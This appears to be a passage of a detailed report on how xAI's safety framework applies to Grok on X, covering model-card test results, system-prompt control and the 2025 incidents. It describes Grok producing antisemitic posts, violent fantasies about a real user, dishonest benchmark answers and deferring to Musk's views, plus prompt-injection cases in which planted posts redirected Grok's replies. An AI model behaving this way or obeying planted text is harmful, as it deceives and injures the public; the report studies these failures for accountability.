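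If X Corp. is the deployer, Grok on X is like any customer's product built on an xAI model, and xAI could argue that its promises cover only what it deploys itself. The sentence in the model card is weak support for this reading, because it appears in an explanation of why political bias matters and xAI was not assigning responsibilities there. However, the sentence does use the company's legal name where "on X" would have been enough.

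Later documents, however, show that by August 2026 xAI was treating Grok on X as its own product. In April 2026 it applied its own acceptable use policy to people who use Grok 4.20 through "our apps, x.com, or the API". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the developer's new name, says that the company planned to add the model to X itself. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is clearer still, because it lists "Grok-in-X" among the company's "consumer surfaces". The evidence is more mixed for the two earlier episodes on X.

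The framework probably applies to Grok on X even if X Corp. is the deployer, because it covers the deployment of xAI's models without specifying who must deploy them. The June 2026 condition that risks be acceptable applies whenever xAI makes a model available on the market, which seems to include supplying it to X Corp. xAI also lists "downstream providers", meaning firms that build on its models, among those who may report incidents.

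### Which company made the promise

The June 2026 framework is a statement by one company, which identifies itself as "xAI LLC" and does not mention X Corp. or SpaceX. The 2025 versions used only "xAI", so it was arguable how much of the group the name covered.

Someone could still argue that the framework is in effect the whole group's policy, because SpaceX owns both the developer and the platform and reports them as one AI segment. On this view, it would be odd for a promise about Grok to apply to only one of the two companies when Musk can redraw the boundary between them whenever he likes.

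SpaceX's ownership of both xAI and X Corp. is good evidence of who can control @grok, but it is poor evidence that any company other than xAI has promised anything about it. The companies remain separate legal persons, and a promise ordinarily binds only the one that makes it. There are exceptions, for instance if X Corp. adopted the framework or authorised xAI to make promises for it, but nothing in the text suggests either. SpaceX had owned both companies for almost five months when the June version took effect, so it had time to add its own name or X Corp.'s, which makes the omission hard to treat as an oversight.

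Suppose X Corp. adds a feature that has @grok answer every post about an election with an argument tailored to its author. This could be harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the June text. X Corp. could keep the feature without breaking any promise in the framework, but xAI would have to consider whether its model still posed an acceptable risk. If it found the risk unacceptable, it could not keep supplying the model for that use without breaking its own promise. The framework would therefore restrain the feature only through xAI, which has the same owner as X Corp.

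### What the model cards measured

In a model card, sometimes called a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. xAI's cards are the best public evidence of what the company examines when it applies the framework.

The framework is ambiguous about whether that should be the model or the deployed product. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its strategy "focuses on individual model behaviors". Yet it made meeting its two numerical criteria a condition for "system deployment", and its safeguards include system prompts and filters, which are part of the product. A score applies to the combination of model, prompt and filter that was tested. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the four cards already mentioned show which combinations the company chose.

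| Model and date on the card | Where people could use it, according to the card | What the card discloses about test conditions | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 20 August 2025 | xAI's consumer apps and API; X, through X Corp. | Safety instructions in the system prompt; separate scores for "Web" and "API" | 43%, API only |
| Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | Web and mobile apps | "Our production system prompt" | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
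| Grok 4.20, 7 April 2026 | Web and mobile apps; x.com also appears as a place of deployment | Mostly the final model in single-agent mode; no product prompt identified | 27%, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.5, 14 July 2026 | API, coding tools, office add-ins; X "at a later date" | The final model; safeguards on or off depending on the test | 0.67%, with new grading |
| Grok 4.6, 12 August 2026 | The same channels; X again "at a later date" | The final model, often inside xAI's coding tool | 1.9%, with new grading |

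None of the five cards reports a score for the @grok account. Starting with Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, so the figures in the last column do not form a trend.

The political bias test in the Grok 4 card is the test most closely related to X. xAI explained that it measures bias because Grok runs on X, where a slanted model could shape public debate. It gave the model pairs of opposed questions, such as whether conservatives or liberals are more violent, and had another model judge whether the two answers differed in tone. The average score was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. But xAI reported this figure only for the API version, and the card has no result for Grok on X.

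xAI's main safeguard against bias and dishonesty in Grok 4 was the system prompt. The company said that its instructions "sharply" reduced both, but did not publish the rates without them. This makes the 43% hard to carry over to @grok, because xAI keeps more than one file of instructions. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to separate changes that it made to two of them in July 2025. If @grok's file lacked the honesty instruction, its dishonesty rate could have been above the framework's limit of 50%, and no published test would have revealed it.

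The margin nearly disappeared with Grok 4.1, whose reasoning version lied in 49% of cases. MASK has 1,000 questions, so the model would have failed with roughly ten more lies. That difference is within the random error of a test this size, and a small change to the prompt might also have produced it. xAI tested both versions with "our production system prompt", which is an improvement on the Grok 4 card, but did not say which product used it.

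The Grok 4.20 card gives the most direct evidence that safety scores depend on the prompt. xAI had an automated auditor press the model to help with misuse while it was carrying out tasks. Grok 4.20 complied in 18% of cases, and in 32% when the auditor also changed the system prompt to encourage misuse. Grok 4 had complied in 16% of cases with or without that change. xAI attributed the difference to the new model following system prompts more closely. Because the auditor's prompts were designed to encourage misuse, the 32% figure is not an estimate of how often @grok would comply. But the more closely a model follows its system prompt, the less its score under one prompt can be used to predict its behaviour under another.

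xAI published no MASK score at all for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work on a question together. It explained that the test replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions for each copy. The 50% limit was still in force, so a reader cannot tell whether this mode met it.

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only meant to read, matters especially on X because @grok reads posts by strangers, any of whom can plant such an instruction. On AgentDojo, a test of this weakness in models that use tools such as email, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. The test settings may have differed, and threads on X differ from email inboxes. Even so, the 33% rate was a good reason to test @grok on real threads before giving it the newer model.

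The cards also contain little evidence on the framework's other criterion, the limit of 1 in 20 (5%) on restricted questions. Of the three cards from the period when this limit applied, only Grok 4.1's has a comparable figure. xAI found that its input filter missed 3% of direct questions on restricted biology, and 20% when the questions came with a prompt injection. The model may still have refused the questions that the filter missed, so the 20% doesn't prove a failure. It does suggest that xAI either left such attacks out of the criterion or relied on the model to refuse them.

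It is unclear whether those filters apply to @grok. In August 2025, xAI said it had put them on "all product surfaces". A year later, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 has extra filters "on some deployment surfaces", but did not say which surfaces.

The refusal scores in the Grok 4 card were also flawed. The card reports that Grok answered 0% of thousands of harmful requests, supposedly in six languages. In November, xAI disclosed that it had mistakenly scored only the English requests. In the corrected test, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7%. The original card therefore gave too good an impression of how Grok treats harmful requests in languages such as Arabic or Japanese, on X or elsewhere.

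Tests of a model's knowledge should carry over better, since the knowledge is in the model itself. But Grok 4's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, with safeguards removed, still differed by product, at 60% through the API and 71% in the consumer version. The card does not explain the gap, but the consumer version may have been able to search the web. @grok can also use search results, so its score might be closer to 71%.

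### Releases that came before their cards

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and had not published one for earlier versions either, according to Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Grok 4's card followed on 20 August and was xAI's first, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nolan attributes the antisemitic posts of July 2025 to a version earlier than Grok 4, so the model that wrote them had no card.

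Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) stated that the developer had released Grok 4.5 with no model card and no safety benchmarks. The article appeared on Forkast, a news site whose pieces seem to be machine-written. It may have been right when it appeared, but Grok 4.5 now has a card, dated 14 July, six days after the launch date given in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) made the same charge about Grok 4.6. That was probably wrong, because the Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, the day SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the release. The date on a card does not prove when it went online, but it is better evidence than Forkast's unsupported statement.

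For X, the list of channels matters more than the delay. Neither model was running on X yet when the developer published these two cards, so its newest safety results in the summer of 2026 were for models that @grok did not use. The cards do not identify the model @grok was running on at the time.

SpaceXAI also wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological knowledge. The June 2026 framework contains no threshold figures, so either the company has unpublished thresholds or it was relying on an older text. An outsider cannot check the claim in either case.

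### X as an alarm

The framework's passages about X are the best evidence that xAI had @grok in mind when it wrote the document. In August 2025, xAI wrote that people mostly use AI in private, which makes it hard for others to report abuse, but that Grok's public answers on X let the company watch what happens and respond quickly. It called this an "accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. In December, xAI kept the passage and added public comments on X to the ways its staff may learn of critical incidents. In June 2026, it dropped the passage about public scrutiny but kept public comments as a way to learn of incidents, and added that it may monitor social media for patterns of use.

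These passages weaken any claim that @grok is wholly outside the framework. xAI cannot easily cite the account as evidence of careful monitoring and also call it another company's product. But using X to find problems does not amount to a promise that Grok will behave well there. In the 2025 versions, xAI tied its rapid response to risks "such as the kind contemplated herein", which refers to the framework's concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

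For some faults, xAI can reasonably rely on Grok's public use to reveal problems, even though that is also where they do harm. If a new model starts flattering users or inventing court cases, thousands of people may notice within a day, and they will try things that no laboratory tester thought of. Each error usually does little harm, and xAI can correct the model before the errors add up.

Monitoring after release works badly when publication itself does the harm. A public post that accuses someone of a crime, or a fake nude of her, has already injured her by the time anyone complains. The complaint may well come from her, which leaves the victim to do the company's monitoring. xAI can still use it to prevent many later cases, which is valuable, but monitoring cannot replace testing before release.

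Public comments on X also miss much of the risk that xAI says they are meant to detect. A person who wants help with a nerve agent will probably ask in a private chat, so no comment on X would reveal the request. Public comments are best at detecting harms that appear in full view, such as abusive replies and sexualised pictures, which the framework does not name.

The framework also doesn't connect the alarm to any particular response. xAI doesn't specify how many complaints count as an incident, who reads them or how soon. An organised campaign could cause a false alarm, and complaints from a real victim with few followers might never set it off.

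### When xAI may test again

In the June 2026 text, xAI lists four occasions for a smaller evaluation between its yearly assessments: the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a material increase in risk through the model's use or its "integrations into xAI's systems", and a reason to think the basis for accepting the risks has changed. The second and third could each bring @grok's behaviour into the framework, depending on how one reads them.

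xAI does not define a serious incident. Read narrowly, the term covers only events within the four named risks, such as a cyberattack that Grok helped to carry out. This fits the purpose of the evaluation, which is to decide whether xAI needs further measures against systemic risk. Read widely, it means what it would mean to anyone else, and a flood of sexualised pictures of real people would qualify. The wide reading has some support in European law. The code of practice from which the June text borrows its terms belongs to the EU's AI Act, and that act counts certain breaches of duties protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. A regulator might expect xAI to use the term in the same sense, though the company has not said that it does.

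The trigger for increased risk depends on what "xAI's systems" means. On a narrow reading, the phrase means systems belonging to xAI LLC, and the company had in mind its own apps or models that help its engineers build new models. A new Grok feature on X would then not count, because X belongs to X Corp. On a wide reading, X counts because the group runs X and Grok as one business.

The grammar supports the wide reading. A model can have "integrations into" a system, but not a "use into" one, so "the model's use" seems to stand alone and cover use anywhere. A button on X that lets strangers alter each other's photographs would then be a new use, whoever owns the platform. The planned arrival of Grok 4.5 on X shows why the choice of reading matters. xAI had already released and assessed the model for coding and office work. On X, it would read strangers' posts and answer in front of their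 followers, which is a different use with different dangers. Under the wide reading, xAI would need to review the model again, whereas under the narrow one the July assessment is enough.

Even read broadly, the framework gives xAI a reason to test Grok on X but doesn't require it to. xAI wrote that it "may" conduct these evaluations, and that the trigger points "may include" the four it lists. It commits more firmly to carrying out the yearly assessment and investigating critical incidents, but neither commitment includes a duty to publish a result for X.

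### Four questions for any incident

Anyone who claims that an incident on X broke the framework has to start with the version in force that day and answer four questions about it:

1. Is the actor bound? xAI is. X Corp. and SpaceX are not, unless they have taken on the promise in some other way.
2. Is the product covered? Grok on X probably is, as a deployment of an xAI model, but a separate image tool is less certain.
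3. Is the risk covered? The harm has to fall within a risk that xAI named, or one that it has chosen to add.
4. Does the text require an act? A "may" gives xAI permission, while a "will" or a criterion for release gives others something to hold it to.

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the claim that xAI broke the framework fails. xAI might still be answerable under the law or because it controlled the product.

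A breach can be hard to prove even for a harm central to the framework. Suppose that in September 2025 a user asks @grok in a public thread how to get round export controls on equipment for growing a dangerous pathogen, and @grok explains how. xAI is bound by the framework, Grok on X is probably covered, and biological weapons are a named risk. But the criterion in force was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on xAI's own set of questions. One answer on X, however dangerous, would not show that xAI had missed that target. A critic would need xAI's test results for a configuration that matched @grok.

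## Who controls what Grok says on X: model, prompt, code and platform features

To match @grok, a test would have to reproduce every step between a user's mention and the published reply. Suppose someone replies "@grok is this true?" to a post claiming that a city has secretly closed a bridge. Software on X detects the mention and starts the bot. Code gathers the post, the thread around it and search results from X and the web, then puts the system prompt in front of this material. The model receives everything as one long text and writes an answer. Filters may check the question, the answer or both. The software then publishes the answer from the @grok account, and X's ranking system affects how many people see it.

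xAI has described parts of this process but apparently never the whole, so the order of the steps and several entries in the table are inferences.

| Step | What can change the reply | Who controls it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Rules on who may summon the account, and where | X Corp. | Inferred from its role as operator of X |
| Gathering context | Code that selects posts and search results, or adds instructions | xAI's staff, at least in part | xAI said in July 2025 that it had repaired this code |
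| System prompt | Standing instructions, with switches for features such as search | xAI | Firm, from xAI's statement of May 2025 |
| Model | Training, and the choice of version | xAI | Firm for training; inferred for the version used on X |
| Filters | The topics they block | xAI | From the framework; their use on @grok is unclear |
| Publication | Deletion, suspension, ranking in users' feeds | X Corp.; xAI can also switch the bot off | Inferred for X Corp.; xAI said it had disabled the bot in July 2025 |

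The fullest account of how xAI checks changes to the bot is a technical statement from July 2025, reproduced on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*. xAI wrote that it first tests a new model separately, then connects it to the bot and tests the combination, including the "specialized system prompt" and the tools, against "the distribution of personas on X". That phrase presumably means simulated users of the kinds that X attracts. xAI's model cards contain no results from these combined tests, and the statement gives no score that the bot must reach before a change goes live.

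People outside both companies can also change a reply, because the code brings in their posts. In February 2025, Willison described an experiment in which Fabian Stelzer posted an instruction on X with an invented word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". When a user included that word in a question, Grok 3 answered with a haiku praising the AI service Glif. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a more targeted version in 2024. At the time, Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, so an attacker could plant text that misled only one person, or only people in the United States. xAI closed all of his reports as "Informational". It may have fixed these specific weaknesses since, but the high rate of successful injections against Grok 4.20 suggests that the general problem remained in 2026.

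The filters matter less for ordinary replies than their place in the table suggests. xAI's framework describes filters for requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but none for insults, false accusations or political slant. The only restraints it describes for these are the model's training and the system prompt, and the prompt is much quicker to change.

### Different instructions for X and the app

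On 16 May 2025, xAI published its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, with separate prompts for the chat assistant, a research feature called DeepSearch, the "Grok Explain" feature on X, and the @grok bot. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), an article on a Chinese developer site, reproduces them.

The assistant's prompt begins by listing Grok 3's abilities to examine X profiles and posts, read files that the user uploads, search the web and remember earlier conversations. The bot's prompt describes Grok as "extremely skeptical", a line quoted in TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of an article from *The Verge*. A sceptical chatbot may be better at resisting false rumours, but it may also treat settled facts as mere media claims.

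Even a complete set of these files would not show what the model received for a given reply. The files are templates with conditional lines, such as one that mentions search unless search is disabled, so they show the possible instructions but not which settings were on. They also omit anything that other code adds afterwards, which mattered in July 2025.

The prompts for different Grok products can also diverge within days. After that month's antisemitic posts, xAI removed an instruction from Grok 3's prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Grok 4's prompt still allowed them, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

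The app does not always have the stricter instructions. Grok's website exposed the prompts for several of its personas, which are characters a user can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that one persona was instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. A fair comparison is therefore between @grok and the app's default mode.

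Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) is the main outside evidence on that comparison. Its testers used the iPhone app, the website and the @grok account between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, on free and paid plans, with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. They concluded that @grok follows weaker content rules than the app. On X, Grok imitated accents, repeated stereotypes more often, and was less definite in saying that well-known conspiracy theories and hoaxes are false. It also gave specific guidance on violence to a test account with a stated age of 14.

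The size of the difference is unknown because Common Sense Media shows paired screenshots but does not report how many prompts it used, how often each service failed, or how often testers repeated a question. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a few pairs can exaggerate or hide a gap. The direction of the difference is more credible because testers saw the same pattern across several subjects.

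The cause is even less certain, because the testers could see Grok's replies but not its rules. @grok may have had weaker rules or been running on a different version of the model. It also writes shorter answers, which leave less room for caveats. Whoever runs the bot makes all of these choices, and users on X get weaker protection whichever explanation is right.

### February 2025: sources about Musk and Trump

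In February 2025, within about a week of Grok 3's release, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt. VentureBeat reported that one line told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line still allowed criticism of either man, but it excluded the evidence for one kind. A user who asked who spreads the most misinformation on X could get an answer based only on sources that left both men out, with no sign that other sources had been excluded.

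Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved at any point.

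No independent evidence confirms or contradicts this account. It is a damaging admission because, if it is true, one employee could rewrite a public product's instructions without anyone else reviewing them. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really do that. Another user replied that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. If that user was right, somebody had approved the line, which would be worse.

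Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open and outsiders had caught the problem. He had a point, since few companies made such an instruction so easy to find. But users found it only after it had begun to affect answers, and its wording made its purpose obvious. An instruction to prefer sources with many followers on X might have had a similar effect without alarming anyone.

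The reports concern the prompt for Grok 3, a model people could use inside X and on the web, and do not specifically mention the @grok account. xAI and X were still separate companies at the time and merged about five weeks later.

### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

The second incident certainly involved the bot on X. For several hours on Wednesday, 14 May 2025, @grok raised the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeats examples collected by *Wired*, in which users had asked about the streaming service HBO Max's new name, cuts to Medicaid and the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. The replies often began on the subject, then turned to an anti-apartheid song and attacks on white farmers. Many of them were then deleted.

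xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, after more than a day of questions from reporters. It said that at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the response bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values. The person had circumvented xAI's review process for code. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI restored the earlier prompt.

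The technical part of this explanation is plausible. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media had already suspected the system prompt, because editing it is the quickest way to change a bot's answers for someone who doesn't care about side effects. Retraining would have taken longer and would probably have produced something less crude. Grok's replies to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci included a claim that its instructions had changed and a supposed text of them, but chatbots often invent such things, so the replies are weak evidence.

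xAI did not say who had made the change. Musk, who comes from South Africa, often shared claims about violence against white people there, and posted several on the day after the incident. This shows that the instruction matched a subject he cared about, but it is not evidence that he wrote or ordered it. "Unauthorized" is also a narrower word than it seems, because it describes the procedure. It leaves open how senior the person was.

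The statement is clearer about which company controls the prompt. xAI investigated the incident, applied its own policies and promised the remedies, although the bot was posting on X Corp.'s platform. By then, both companies were in the same group.

### What became of the promised controls

xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to incidents with Grok's answers.

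xAI began publishing Grok's prompts at once, but the published record soon proved incomplete. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, xAI blamed several instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's list of these instructions and reports that this one appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI was updating the public copy by hand and urged it to update the copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would have helped with ordinary edits, but not necessarily with instructions that other code adds later.

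On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still described the public copy as the prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok bot, but listed the last update as 18 November 2025, one day after the date on the Grok 4.1 model card. In the ten months between, xAI released several models, including Grok 4.20, which people could use through x.com. It is far more likely that xAI changed @grok's instructions during that time without publishing the changes than that the instructions stayed the same. If so, xAI has stopped keeping its promise.

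Outsiders can't directly observe xAI's review of prompt changes. The July incident doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise to review them, because by its own account an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back old instructions. xAI might have had a second person approve every edit to the prompt file and still missed this. But the incident does show that the control was too narrow, because it needed to cover all the text that reaches the model, whichever file it comes from.

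In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator John Hickenlooper's office published that July, legislators asked what tests xAI runs before it updates Grok and whether any of them measure the risk of antisemitism. They also asked about the checks promised in May and stated that Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after the 14 May update.

The evidence on monitoring is unfavourable to xAI. The faulty code went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 that afternoon. A night shift reading @grok's posts might have caught the problem sooner, although the worst abuse may not have started until after daybreak. In its statement, xAI said that "technical staff" monitor the bot with help from users' feedback. It did not mention the team it had promised in May, and it does not seem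 to have announced hiring one since.

### A safeguard that staff can rewrite

xAI added system prompts to the framework's list of safeguards after all three of these episodes. In the drafts of February 2025, xAI had named three possible safeguards against malicious use: training Grok to refuse, filters, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the patterns inside a model that lead to hazardous answers. In August, xAI dropped the circuit breakers and put system prompts in their place, as "high priority instructions" to enforce its basic refusal policy. It also relied on the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive users.

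A system prompt can be a safeguard. If Grok starts inventing court cases, an instruction to check them can reduce the problem the same afternoon, while retraining might take weeks. The prompt also applies to everyone who uses the product, including people who wouldn't think to ask for more care.

But a prompt is an odd kind of safeguard, because it can loosen the model's restraints as easily as it can add them. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents keeps doing so until somebody rebuilds it, while a prompt's effect can change with each edit. An employee can add "do not shy away from offending people" directly below "refuse criminal requests" without formally removing the safeguard.

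In both 2025 versions of the framework that followed the drafts, xAI said it trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which instructions from the operator outrank those from users or from text the model reads. This protects @grok against a stranger who plants a command in a thread. The same training also makes the model more likely to follow instructions from anyone who can edit the prompt, so it can make an insider's bad edit more effective.

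No version of the framework requires a risk review each time somebody edits a prompt. The closest requirement in the 2025 versions, still there in December, was that a system could be deployed only while "maintaining" an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions. An edit that raised the rate to 1 in 10 would arguably have made the product fail that requirement the same day. But xAI did not promise to rerun the test after an edit, so it might not have known.

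In June 2026, xAI kept system prompts on its list of safeguards but wrote that it uses the safeguards "as appropriate", and it no longer mentioned an instruction against deceiving users. xAI may carry out a new evaluation when it releases an updated model, among other occasions, but a new prompt for an old model is not an updated model. A prompt edit could still qualify if it materially changed the grounds for accepting the model's risks, but someone at xAI would first have to notice the change.

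xAI could object that a formal review of every edit would be absurd. AI companies adjust their prompts all the time, often for trivial reasons. Platformer mentions a review of the 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, a rival chatbot, which found many small fixes of this sort, including one that tells the model that Trump is president. If each correction needed a full risk assessment, companies would leave mistakes in place for longer.

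That is a good argument against a full assessment but not against a small one. xAI could automatically run the same few hundred questions before each edit goes live, and have a second person review any edit that changes the answers by more than a set amount. Its July statement suggests that it already does some such testing for @grok. The framework could have committed xAI to this testing and named a person responsible for it.

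### Who directs the changes

*The New York Times* measured the effect of prompt edits by putting political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. After xAI told Grok in early July 2025 to be "politically incorrect", Grok answered that data since 2016 linked the left to more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination.

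The experiment suggests that a prompt can greatly change a model's answers on some subjects but hardly at all on others, where the effects of training seem to persist. It also shows how little effort this kind of influence takes, since a few sentences were enough. The results can't show who chose those sentences, but the order of events gives some indication.

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and had promised to overhaul it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved @grok significantly and that users would notice the difference. PolitiFact, citing reporting by *The Verge*, says that xAI changed the public prompt over that weekend to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. These instructions closely followed the direction Musk had set in public, and xAI made them as official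 policy, unlike the edits of February and May.

This is strong circumstantial evidence that Musk directs the general line, but it does not show that he chooses the wording. An order from Musk and an employee's guess at what Musk would like can produce the same edit. Babuschkin's account of February suggests a guess, because the employee apparently thought shielding Musk from criticism would help the company. If so, reviewing edits is not enough on its own, because the reviewer may also be guessing what Musk wants.

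Grok 4 showed a similar tendency without any instruction to do so. In July 2025, when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. TechCrunch reported a case in which the model's visible reasoning on immigration policy included a search for Musk's views. A question about the best type of mango triggered no such search. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for those of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company.

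While this lasted, Musk could in principle have changed some of Grok's answers by posting on X, with no edit for anyone to review. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt instructing Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A little over a week earlier, xAI had used the prompt to carry out Musk's wishes.

There is much less evidence on how X and xAI combined their teams after they merged in March 2025. The best public evidence is again on GitHub, where xAI's account now holds both Grok's prompts and the code for X's "For You" feed, which selects posts for each user. xAI was still updating the feed's code in September 2026. This suggests that the same organisation publishes both, and perhaps that the same engineers work on both.

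It does not show which company employs those engineers or whether X Corp. must approve new versions of @grok before they go live. xAI's July statement does not clarify this either, because it uses "we" for the people who repaired the code, tested the bot and switched it off on X. An organisation chart or a list of the people with permission to change @grok's prompt would be more informative than any of the public documents.

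## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI has explained the failure of July 2025 in more detail than any other, down to the hour when the faulty code went live and the sentences it blamed. The company had an obvious interest in the answer it gave, which was that its language model was not at fault. But the account is specific enough for outsiders to compare it with what users saw that week.

### From the announcement to the apology

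Musk had been promising a different Grok since June. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his plan to have xAI's next model "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain on the result. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that covid vaccines had killed millions. There is no public evidence that xAI trained a model on these replies.

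On Friday 4 July, Musk announced the improved @grok, and over the weekend xAI added the prompt lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims. A larger edit also seems to have removed lines about being careful with posts on X and with search results. Wyatt Walls, the user who had exposed the February prompt, noticed the removal, and *No, Grok, No*, a blog post thezvi wrote the following Wednesday, includes his remark.

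Users soon saw the difference in @grok's answers. When one asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, @grok said it would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) covered that answer in *Fortune* on Tuesday morning. In another thread, @grok agreed that a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films and named Jewish executives, though it attributed some of this to critics.

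The code update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, and on Tuesday the replies became far worse. An account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". @grok responded to the surname with a meme that ties Jewish names to left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in another reply it approved of the methods of the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler" after a user offered it a choice between that name and an antisemitic alternative.

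Besides its antisemitic posts, Grok wrote violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, an X user, who complained that it was publishing such material about members of the public. In Turkey it posted vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk.

Most of the evidence for individual posts is screenshots, because @grok's posts soon disappeared. Users picked the most shocking posts to screenshot, and thezvi points out that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions that a screenshot doesn't show. These are good reasons to be careful with any one example, but they don't cast doubt on the episode itself, since xAI confirmed that @grok had gone wrong and apologised for it.

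xAI disabled @grok's replies on Tuesday afternoon, some sixteen hours after the update. At around the same time, the account described its earlier posts as an error by "an earlier model iteration". A more official statement followed within about an hour. In it xAI said it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Click2Houston's *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) dates that statement to early Wednesday, but Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) carried it while it was still Tuesday evening in America.

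On Wednesday 9 July, a Turkish criminal court ordered a ban on Grok at the request of the Ankara prosecutor, who cited a threat to public order. But Turkey blocked only some of Grok's content, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Poland's digital minister said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned the same day without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether her departure was related to Grok. Late that evening xAI released Grok 4, as it had planned before the incident.

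Late on Friday night in America, when it was already 12 July in Europe, the company apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025) and gave its explanation.

### The instructions that came back

According to xAI, the fault was in code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares the text before the model receives it. The update reactivated eleven retired instructions and added them to @grok's existing input. *Groks instructies* reproduces all of them. Most look harmless, such as those to reply in the language of the post or to make no promises to users.

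xAI blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that" in its answer. The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

These could combine when a user writes something hateful and another user tags @grok underneath. The code gives the model the whole thread, along with an instruction to match its tone and another that removes any reluctance to offend. @grok could then reply with something hateful too. If somebody asks a follow-up question, the thread may include that reply, which makes the tone @grok has to match even worse. xAI described part of this when it said the instructions made @grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the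 same X thread".

Engadget notes that some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Mirroring the thread explains these less well. Another of the retired instructions might help explain them, because it told Grok that it must mention any backstory or world event related to a post, but xAI did not list it among the causes.

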